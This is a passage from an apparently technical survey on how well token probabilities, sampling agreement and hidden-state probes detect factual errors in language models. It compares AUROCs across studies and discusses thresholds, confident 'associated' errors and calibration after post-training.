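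Hidden-state probes are classifiers that read the model's internal activity, like the familiarity probes in the previous section. They need only one answer, but they require access to that activity, which companies rarely give. They also need labelled examples.

### Results on short answers

The scores do best on trivia questions with short answers. Gabriel and Wang tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from the factual question sets TriviaQA and PopQA. First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820. For comparison, sampling ten more answers per question and measuring the share that agreed in meaning with the original gave 0.793, and asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave 0.700.

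The first-token score's lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. The two scores had a correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average. For short answers, then, the distribution over the first token already contains much of the information in ten extra samples.

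Entropy over the whole answer does about as well. Moslonka and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on TriviaQA. The plain entropy production rate reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81, and the trained version reached 0.82 to 0.86. The consistency method of Manakul and colleagues, which used ten extra samples, reached 0.70 to 0.81. An AI judge supplied the labels and agreed with human annotators on 96% of 1,333 answers.

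Results are less even when the model answers from a text in its prompt. Qiao and colleagues used four question sets, two of which, SQuAD and CoQA, supply a passage. These are their AUROCs for Llama 2 7B:

| Question set | Passage supplied? | Mean log-probability | Least probable token | Lowest span confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
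| TriviaQA | No | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| CoQA | Yes | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Without a passage, the scores are within a few points of each other. With a passage, the mean log-probability falls well below 0.5, so it usually ranks a right answer as more suspect than a wrong one. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same reversal, but Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B did not.

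The labels may be partly responsible. Qiao and colleagues labelled these answers with automatic rules, without human judges. Under one of their two rules, an answer counts as right if its word overlap with a reference answer is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the reference is "Warsaw" and the model writes "She was born in Warsaw". Only one of the five words matches, so the overlap score is 0.33 and the answer counts as wrong. A full sentence also contains many easy tokens, which raise its mean log-probability. A model that often answers in full sentences would therefore produce many correct answers that have a high mean log-probability but are labelled wrong. The table uses the other rule, which compares the meaning of the two texts but could also penalize added words.

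The same bias would make the minimum and the lowest span confidence look better than they are, since longer answers have more chances to contain an improbable token. Among answers labelled correct, longer ones looked more suspect on both scores. At a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers, lowest span confidence wrongly flagged 30% of the shortest quarter of correct answers and 71% of the longest quarter.

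### Results on longer text

Long answers such as biographies and summaries are harder to score because they mix true and false claims. In an early test in 2023, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators checked all 1,908 sentences. Flagging sentences at random would give an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.73, because 73% of them contained an error. Ranking sentences by their mean token log-probability gave 0.83, and ranking them by their least probable token gave 0.88.

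Those figures mostly reflect passages about people GPT-3 knew almost nothing about. When the researchers excluded wholly invented passages and looked only for entirely false sentences, the mean log-probability scored 0.39 and the least probable token 0.36, against 0.30 for random flagging. Comparing each sentence with 20 further samples scored 0.53. A detector can therefore be good at identifying people the model knows nothing about but still struggle to find a false sentence in a mostly true biography.

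HalluEntity, the dataset from *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), tests the second task. It divides 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, of which 15% are false. The paper computes each score from the probabilities of 17 open models. The precision and recall below are for Llama 3 8B, at the threshold that best balances the two.

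| Score | AUROC across 17 models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.54–0.62 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.54–0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.56–0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.65–0.71 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.74–0.79 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Flagging every unit would give a precision of 0.15, so the first three scores are barely useful. SAR multiplies each token's negative log-probability by how much the sentence's meaning changes without that token. It gives too little weight to both halves of names such as "Santa Cruz", because removing either half hardly changes the meaning. Focus adds a token's negative log-probability to its entropy, then adds 0.9 times an average of earlier tokens' scores, weighted by the model's attention. It sets the score of every token that isn't a keyword to zero.

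That last step probably accounts for much of Focus's lead. The 18,785 units include words such as "is" and "an", which count as true under the labelling rules. Focus never flags these words, though it does flag many correct names.

The plain scores also tend to flag the wrong part of a sentence. In these biographies, 9% of the first six words of a sentence were false, compared with 36% of the last six. But log-probabilities gave more false alarms at the start of sentences and more misses at the end. A sentence can continue in many ways at its start and in far fewer near its end.

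For generated summaries and longer answers, Qiao and colleagues used 899 responses from RAGTruth, the collection with marked errors that Snel and Oh also studied. The mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.47, the least probable token 0.43 and the lowest span confidence 0.59. The least probable token and the lowest-scoring pair of words usually fail to show a reader where the error is. In the 411 responses that contained an error, the token fell inside a marked error only 1% of the time, and the pair overlapped one 14% of the time.

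Probes do better than semantic entropy on long text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to the task. This suggests that a model's internal activity contains information about invention that sampling more answers does not reveal.

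### Trained detectors on new questions

A trained detector needs to work on questions unlike its training examples. When Moslonka and colleagues moved their trained score from TriviaQA to WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, its AUROC fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.65–0.73. The untrained score also fell, to 0.63–0.68, so the new questions were harder for both entropy-based scores, but training still helped a little.

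The same detector did much better on a different task. The researchers wrote 50 questions about a company's annual report and had each model answer with and without the relevant pages. The trained score distinguished answers given with the pages from those given without them, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.94. A model can rarely know a specific figure from a company report without the document, so these questions are much like the one about Varrowby's birthplace. But the test covers a single 81-page report, and it measures whether the pages were missing, not whether each answer was false.

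Changing the language causes larger losses. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors for six models that can answer in English and Arabic. Each detector used features of the model's hidden states, attention and token probabilities. The probability features included the top candidate's lowest probability at any position, and the number of positions where the top candidate's probability was below 0.1. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, from an Arabic translation of it, and from HalluScore, an Arabic benchmark. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.83.

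Training in one language and testing in the other usually lowered the AUROC, sometimes to below 0.5. On the Arabic questions, the detector for Silma, a model optimized for Arabic, reached 0.79 when trained in Arabic but 0.43 when trained in English. Phi-4-mini was an exception, at 0.78 either way. The researchers also trained detectors on one group of features at a time. Hidden states were the most informative, and token probabilities were the least consistent. Shuffling the probability features generally hardly changed the AUROC, so they added little to the other features.

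### Why the studies disagree

Average entropy has an AUROC of about 0.8 in one study, but token entropy performs close to chance in another. The difference in tasks explains part of the gap. A short trivia answer consists mostly of the fact in question, so averaging over it hides little. In a biography, the detector has to pick out one false detail among many true ones.

A detector's performance also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. The HalluEntity scores come from models that didn't write the biographies, so they measure how probable ChatGPT's text is under Llama or Qwen. Manakul and colleagues had already found that another model's probabilities are a poor substitute for those of the model that wrote the text. Scoring GPT-3's sentences with the mean log-probability from LLaMA 30B lowered the result from 0.83 to 0.75, close to the 0.73 for random flagging. This may also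 be why larger models did no better on HalluEntity, since they didn't write the text either, even though they may contain more knowledge.

The definition of an error can change the results even when the model and questions are the same. Two studies, one by Gabriel and Wang and the other by Qiao and colleagues, tested Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. An AI judge labeled the answers for the first column below, while the labels for the other columns are based on similarity to a reference answer.

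| Model | First-token confidence | Mean log-probability | Least probable token | Lowest span confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The studies used different question samples and instructions, and the similarity labels may favour scores that penalize length, so we can't conclude that first-token confidence is the worst of the four. A fair comparison would need both sets of scores on the same answers with the same labels.

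Answer length may also affect the scores, but the evidence is mixed. Gabriel and Wang found that first-token confidence was slightly lower for longer answers. On PopQA the relationship almost vanished once they controlled for whether the answer was right, since wrong answers tend to be longer. On TriviaQA a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models. Length seems to explain little of the variation in confidence among these short answers.

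Qiao and colleagues tested lowest span confidence on long text by pairing RAGTruth responses that contained errors with error-free ones from the same task and model and of similar length. It rated the response with an error as more suspect in 52% of 8,142 pairs, where chance would give 50%. Most of its overall AUROC of 0.59 therefore seems to come from differences between tasks, models and lengths, and very little from recognizing errors.

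### What a threshold does

AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but a working detector also needs a cutoff for flagging them. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answers are invented, and a detector catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the sound answers. It flags 35 of the 50 invented answers and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. Yet if the scores of invented and sound answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.83, which is about as good as the results on trivia questions.

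As before, the value of a flag depends on how common inventions are:

| Invented answers per 1,000 | Invented and flagged | Sound but flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Share of unflagged answers that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 198 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 35 | 190 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 140 | 160 | 47% | 8.6% |
| 500 | 350 | 100 | 78% | 27.3% |

Research benchmarks tend to resemble the bottom rows. The three models that Gabriel and Wang tested were wrong on 76% of the PopQA questions, and most of the GPT-3 sentences in the 2023 study contained errors. A detector that looks precise on such data will raise mostly false alarms in a product that is usually right. Yeh and colleagues saw this within a single dataset, where every score performed poorly on biographies in which less than a tenth of the units were false. The combined measure of precision and recall was around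 0.2 out of 1.

A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more inventions. Under the same bell-curve assumption, cutting false alarms from 20% to 5% would lower the share of inventions caught from 70% to 39%. Of 1,000 answers with 50 inventions, the check would then flag about 20 invented and 48 sound ones. A larger share of the flags would be correct (29%), but the check would miss about 30 inventions.

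A threshold chosen on one type of question may not suit another. Qiao and colleagues chose the best threshold on each of their four question sets and applied it to the other three. They scored each method by averaging the share of wrong answers it flagged and the share of right answers it passed, so guessing would score 50%. Lowest span confidence averaged 69%, ranging from 62% to 75% depending on the question sets, while semantic entropy and the least probable token each averaged 64%.

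### Declining below a threshold

A developer can also use a threshold to decide when the system should withhold its answer. Gabriel and Wang propose this use for first-token confidence. When the score is low, the system could decline to answer, search for a source or pass the question to a person. The check takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities. Gabriel and Wang don't test such a system, but they advise developers to set the threshold on questions from the intended subject and to report both the error rate and how many questions the system still answers.

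In the example with 50 inventions, withholding all 225 flagged answers would leave 775, of which 15 would be invented. The share of invented answers would fall from 5% to 1.9%, but users would lose 190 sound answers. Withholding the flagged answers is worthwhile if an invented answer does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as withholding a sound one (190 ÷ 35). That is probably true of questions about medical doses but not of pub quiz questions. With the stricter threshold, the ratio drops to about 2.4, but twice as many inventions reach the user.

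## False answers with high token probabilities

A check that flags improbable tokens accepts all the others, so relying on it means assuming Conclusion B, that probable tokens signal truth. Even when a high probability rules out a blind guess, the model may have learned something false, or something true about a different subject.

In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a model answers "yes" to the question "Is Sting a police officer?" with a probability of 0.70, probably because Sting sang in a band called the Police. This is a log-probability of −0.36, which is too high for most thresholds to flag.

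### Brenda Johnston and Barack Obama

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) contrast two ways of getting a fact wrong. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about her may write "Portland". Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it may write "Chicago", though he was born in Honolulu. Nothing connects Johnston with Portland, but a lot of text mentions Obama and Chicago together.

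They call an error like "Portland" unassociated and one like "Chicago" associated. An unassociated error is a confabulation, since the model has no knowledge behind it. An associated error misapplies a real connection. The paper makes the same mistake in its example of a true sentence based on the connection, which says that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

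To sort real errors into these classes, the researchers use the fact that attention carries what the model has stored about a name to the position where the answer will appear. They block the attention to the name and measure how much the next-token distribution changes. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution P and the blocked distribution Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p ln(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q ln(q ÷ m), where m = (p + q) ÷ 2

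With natural logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose there are three candidate cities, and the model gives "Chicago" 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. With Obama's name blocked, it gives "Chicago" 0.10 and the others 0.45 each. The divergence is 0.37. For Johnston, suppose blocking the name lowers "Portland" from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises the others from 0.30 to 0.35 each. The divergence is only 0.006, because the name hardly affected the answer.

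An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for the model's correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The team applied this rule to 12,293 questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The example of Obama's birthplace was not among them.

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
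| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's, but the exact shares depend on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. Many correct answers must fall below their own average, so the unassociated class probably includes some errors that depend on the name a good deal. The rule also tends to put confident errors in the associated class because, as the example with three cities shows, blocking the name can move a concentrated distribution much further than a spread-out one.

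### Output probabilities and hidden states

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well five signals separate each class of error from correct answers. Only one is an output probability. Three others come from the model's internal activity, and the last is the number of Wikipedia page views for the person. The figures are AUROCs.

| Signal | Source | Unassociated, LLaMA | Associated, LLaMA | Unassociated, Mistral | Associated, Mistral |
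|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Output | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Activity at the name | Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | Attention weights | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Activity at the last token | Hidden states | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Page views | Outside the model | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

For LLaMA, the signals score 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. The answer's probability works well on unassociated errors, as the argument from probability to truth predicts, but is no better than chance on associated errors. Probes of hidden states do somewhat better on associated errors but are still unreliable. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

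The same contrast appeared when they trained LLaMA to decline questions. In one run, they trained it to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It declined a similar share, 29.5%, of the questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

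A likely reason is that unassociated errors resemble one another inside the model. When the model has little information about a name, its internal activity depends mostly on the wording of the question, and training can teach it to refuse when that shared pattern appears. The activity behind associated errors varies with the person, as it does for correct answers, so there is less of a shared pattern to learn.

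These results come from base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and four types of question.

### How a wrong association wins

A model can give a wrong answer that is associated with the question even when the question rules that answer out. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician is associated with Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label is more strongly associated with Clapton than with Stewart in the model, although it fits both.

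In their account, the odds between a right and a wrong answer depend on two ratios:

odds of right to wrong ∝ (overall strength of right ÷ overall strength of wrong) × (link from question to right ÷ link from question to wrong)

Suppose both musicians are equally prominent in the training text, but the label is linked to Clapton four times as strongly as to Stewart. The clue about the All-Stars then has to favour Stewart by more than four to one for the model to answer correctly. If it favours him by only two to one, the model gives Clapton a probability of 0.67.

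The researchers tested the effect of frequency with 50 pairs of fictional people. They trained three models further on facts about each pair and varied how often one shared fact appeared with one person rather than the other. The more uneven the exposure, the more that fact shifted the model towards the person it had appeared with more often. Measured in log-probability per token, the effect rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

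The strength of an association can't show whether an answer is true, because correct answers depend on associations too. Tong and colleagues measured how much more readily a model linked a clue to one candidate than to the other, and the gap was almost the same in questions the model got wrong (0.34) and right (0.32).

Larger models show similar behaviour. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated the strength of the association between a question and the model's answer by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. The models' stated confidence rose with this ratio, as did the agreement among ten answers to the same question. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, they could also compute scores from token probabilities.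 Where the association was strongest, most error detectors performed barely better than chance.

The model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has an overlap score of 0.079 with the Association and 0.010 with the Academy, so the wrong answer fits her profession better than the correct one does.

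### Errors on questions the model can answer

In some associated errors, the model may never have learned the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), which come from largely the same group, ruled this out as far as they could by looking only at errors on questions that the model could also answer correctly.

Both studies test whether a model knows an answer by asking the question repeatedly. *HACK* has each model answer a question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, and counts the answer as known only if all six answers match the reference. By this test, the models knew the answers to roughly two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions.

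The researchers then put the known questions in different settings. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one setting is a child asking for help with a school project. The other, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, is about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. *HACK* adds ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Even these additions could cause errors. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. The models answered 3% to 14% of known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, question set and setting.

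A model could give six right answers just because it handles one style of prompt well, so Simhi and colleagues added a second check in *HACK*. They shifted the model's internal activity in a direction that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. This might help the model produce a fact it has, but it can't supply one it lacks. The shift corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports their sorting of questions into known and unknown, though most errors in both groups remained uncorrected.

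Both studies use the same three measures of certainty: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they choose the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. The table shows what percentage of Mistral 7B's errors on known questions counted as certain in *HACK*. "Assistant" means the version trained to follow instructions.

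| Measure | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, assistant | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6 | 22.4 | 39.6 | 28.7 |
| Gap between top two | 18.1 | 21.8 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 31.2 |

Across all the models in *HACK*, 9% to 43% of errors on known questions were confident, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives a similar range of 10% to 40%. Errors on known questions are uncommon. The base version of Mistral got about 5% of known TriviaQA questions wrong, and about 18% of those errors had a high first-token probability, so confident errors affected roughly 1% of known questions. On Natural Questions, the share was closer to 4%.

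The label "high certainty" can also overstate how certain a model was. In one of the settings in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the threshold for Mistral was a first-token probability of 0.5, which leaves up to half the probability for other answers. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that the right answer also had substantial probability in 16% to 47% of errors across nine models.

The same questions tend to produce confident errors even when the prompt is worded differently. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of confident errors from differently worded prompts, measuring overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by probability, the overlap was 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for equally large random samples of errors.

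### Common misconceptions

A third source of confident errors is training text that is itself wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the false claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney (it is Canberra). A base model learns to predict what people write, so if 80% of the relevant sentences in its training text named Sydney, a perfect predictor of that text would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.80. More training on the same text would not correct the error, because 0.80 would already be the best prediction of that text. Both studies by Simhi and colleagues exclude cases where the model has learned a falsehood as its answer.

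Cho and colleagues tested several detectors on TruthfulQA, a question set built around misconceptions. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 or 0.52 on the four models they compared, and semantic entropy had 0.55 to 0.60. A third method, often called P(True), scored 0.44 to 0.64. It uses the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is true.

Probes of hidden states did far better, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94. This seems to contradict Cheang and colleagues, perhaps partly because Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers, whereas Cheang and colleagues used errors the models had produced themselves. The probes' performance also depended heavily on the type of question. When Cho and colleagues trained them on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on other sets, the AUROCs fell to between 0.39 and 0.66. A probe could do well on TruthfulQA by learning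 to recognize popular misconceptions, which would not help with the name of somebody's father. Training on several question sets at once restored much of the performance in the larger models.

Earlier work also suggests that when a model is confidently wrong, its internal states rarely encode the truth clearly. Liu and colleagues compared probes of those states with output probabilities in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On two of three question sets, the probe was seldom confidently right when the output was confidently wrong. Most disagreements arose because either the probe or the output was unsure.

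### Why fictitious people make an easy test

A model has no stored facts about Edmund Varrowby to confuse with one another and no popular misconceptions about him to repeat. Most errors in a test on fictitious people are therefore unassociated, the kind that token probabilities detect best. A detector that does well on such a test may do much worse on questions about well-known people.

Cheang and colleagues provide figures for a rough estimate. They divided the people in their questions into three groups by Wikipedia page views. These are LLaMA's answers in the least and most popular groups:

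| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

About 1% of errors about the least popular people are associated, compared with 29% for the most popular. AUROC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, so the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two classes, weighted by how common each class is. If the answer's probability has an AUROC of 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49 on associated ones in both groups, its overall AUROC is 0.86 for the least popular people and 0.75 for the most popular.

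The difference is larger when measured by the share of errors caught. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the check catches 75% of unassociated errors but only about 20% of associated ones, because their probabilities look like those of correct answers. The check would catch about 74% of all errors about the least popular people and about 59% of those about the most popular. If a model seldom guessed blindly about famous people, nearly all its remaining errors about them might be associated, and the check would do no better than flagging answers at random.

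Invented people can still make a hard test, because a name can carry information about a person who doesn't exist, as the Korean-sounding names in the study by Saynova and colleagues showed. To vary the strength of this effect, Wang and colleagues trained small models on made-up biographies in which a surname determined an attribute, such as a birthplace, in a chosen share of cases. They then invented new people by changing the middle names of those in the training text, and asked the models where the new people were born. Some detectors easily told the known people from the invented ones when surnames were uninformative, but performed much worse when surnames determined the attribute 90% of the time.

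If 90% of people with a certain surname were born in one city, 0.90 is a sensible probability for that city when a new person has the same surname, even though the model has no other information about that person. Wang and colleagues also prove that, within a simplified class of models, those that generalise well become confident about unseen cases wherever the training data contain a strong pattern.

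A developer could use this to design harder tests, with invented people whose names strongly suggest a nationality or profession. Such tests still wouldn't cover the case of Obama and Chicago, which requires a real person the model has learned a lot about.

### Why repeated samples agree on the same error

Asking the model several times and comparing the answers is not an independent check, because every sample comes from the same model. If it gives the false answer "Chicago" a probability of 0.99 as Obama's birthplace, ten samples will all be "Chicago" about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904). When all ten agree, their semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a true answer with the same probability. Sampling measures how concentrated the model's distribution is, which the token probabilities already show.

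Cheang and colleagues checked this with five answers per question. Agreement between answers separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.62.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the greedy-decoded answer, and inconsistent otherwise. The AUROCs below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, with the probes trained and tested on the same question set.

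| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly here because the definition selects errors on which the samples agree. The results for mean log-probability are more informative because the definition doesn't directly use it. Mean log-probability lost nearly all its ability to detect these errors, which suggests that sampling and token probabilities mostly fail on the same questions.

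Other measures of uncertainty can also miss stable errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests models on questions that depend on a definition they have not been given. Disagreement across ten samples was a weak predictor of errors. One model's own confidence score had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.66 on three sets of questions.

Repeated sampling under different settings can sometimes reveal uncertainty that the original token probabilities don't show. According to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), small models often answer multiple-choice questions with a token probability above 0.999 even when they are wrong. In one example, the model chose D with an entropy of zero, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Five draws from a distribution that gives D more than 0.999 would almost never differ that much, so the samples must have come from different settings,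 such as a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution.

Changing the model or the question probably helps more than asking the same question again. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe of a second model's hidden states improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models. Tong and colleagues removed the most influential keyword from the question and had the model answer again. If a misleading association caused the wrong answer, removing the keyword often makes the right one more probable. This method reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists whose details the model had proved able to recall.

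### What a high probability is still worth

Token probabilities still rank answers better than chance overall. In both studies by Simhi and colleagues, right answers were more certain than wrong ones on the whole, even with the confident errors included. Weighting the two classes by their numbers in LLaMA's answers gives an AUROC of about 0.80 for the data of Cheang and colleagues. *REWIND* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.75 for mean token entropy on 500 mathematics problems. On three ordinary question sets, Cho and colleagues found that P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 with one model, about as good as probes of its hidden states.

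Even when the overall ranking is good, answers at the top can still be false. The next table applies the earlier assumptions to 1,000 answers about the most popular people in the study by Cheang and colleagues.

| Answers kept | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 520 | 140 | 340 | 52% |
| Threshold keeps 80% of correct answers | 416 | 112 | 85 | 68% |
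| Threshold keeps 40% of correct answers | 208 | 56 | 14 | 75% |

A stricter threshold removes nearly all the unassociated errors, but it removes associated errors at the same rate as correct answers. The share of correct answers therefore can't rise above 79% (520 ÷ 660) at any threshold. The evidence supports a weaker version of Conclusion B, that a high probability makes an answer more likely to be true, mostly because the answer is less likely to be a blind guess.

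How useful token probabilities are for detecting errors depends on the mix of inconsistent and self-consistent errors, which may change as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted both types on science questions for models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Those models date from 2024, and larger ones may behave differently. If the trend has continued, current models make fewer errors overall, but a larger share are self-consistent errors, which neither token probabilities nor repeated samples can detect.

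## How training and serving change what the probabilities mean

A log-probability of −0.36 is a probability of 0.70. But one model may be right on 70% of the answers it gives that probability, and another on only 50%. This depends on how developers train the models. The conclusions a user can draw from the number also depend on what the company running the model reports.

### Calibration in base models

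Training a base model pushes its probabilities towards real frequencies. At each position in the training text, the model's loss is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Suppose that whenever the model gives its top candidate 0.70, that candidate comes next only 60% of the time. If everything else counts as a single alternative, the average loss in these cases is

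−0.6 ln 0.70 − 0.4 ln 0.30 = 0.696

If the model gave the candidate 0.60 instead, the loss would be

−0.6 ln 0.60 − 0.4 ln 0.40 = 0.673

When a model's probabilities differ from how often tokens actually occur, training can easily reduce the loss by correcting them. A well-trained base model should therefore be close to calibrated on the kind of text it learned from.

A model can be calibrated even if its probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every answer a probability of 0.30 and was right 30% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Calibration can also mean matching the frequencies in the training text, which may repeat a misconception.

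Early tests used multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that base models were well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred responses. The probabilities of the options A to D closely matched how often they were right before this training, but much less closely afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints the two plots as evidence that post-training can undo calibration.

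### Calibration over meanings

Most questions allow many phrasings of the same answer, so a model that is calibrated over single tokens may not be calibrated over answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration over answers on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. If 35 of the 50 responses meant "Paris", the confidence was 0.70.

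Across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and response style, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a full sentence. This held even for models with under a billion parameters. Small models were right less often but correspondingly less confident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the same argument about easy improvements. A model that is too confident in "Paris" can reduce its loss by making every response that means "Paris" less probable. Because it generates one token at a time, it has to start this adjustment at the first token, before the phrasing is determined. It can do so only if it can already predict how likely its answer is to be "Paris". The team tested this on grade-school maths problems by training a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models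 whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated.

Many post-trained models were overconfident. A comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B suggests that the type of post-training matters. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further to favour the higher-rated of two responses was much worse calibrated. Imitation uses the same loss as base training, which penalizes a mismatch between probability and frequency, whereas preference training has no such penalty.

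Even for a well-calibrated base model, these results don't mean that the log-probability of one response is a calibrated confidence in the answer. The measure adds up the probabilities of all the ways of saying "Paris", but a user who sees one response gets the probability of only one wording.

### Why a calibrated model makes errors

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that a base model whose probabilities match its training text must make some errors, even if that text contains none. Their proof links writing true statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

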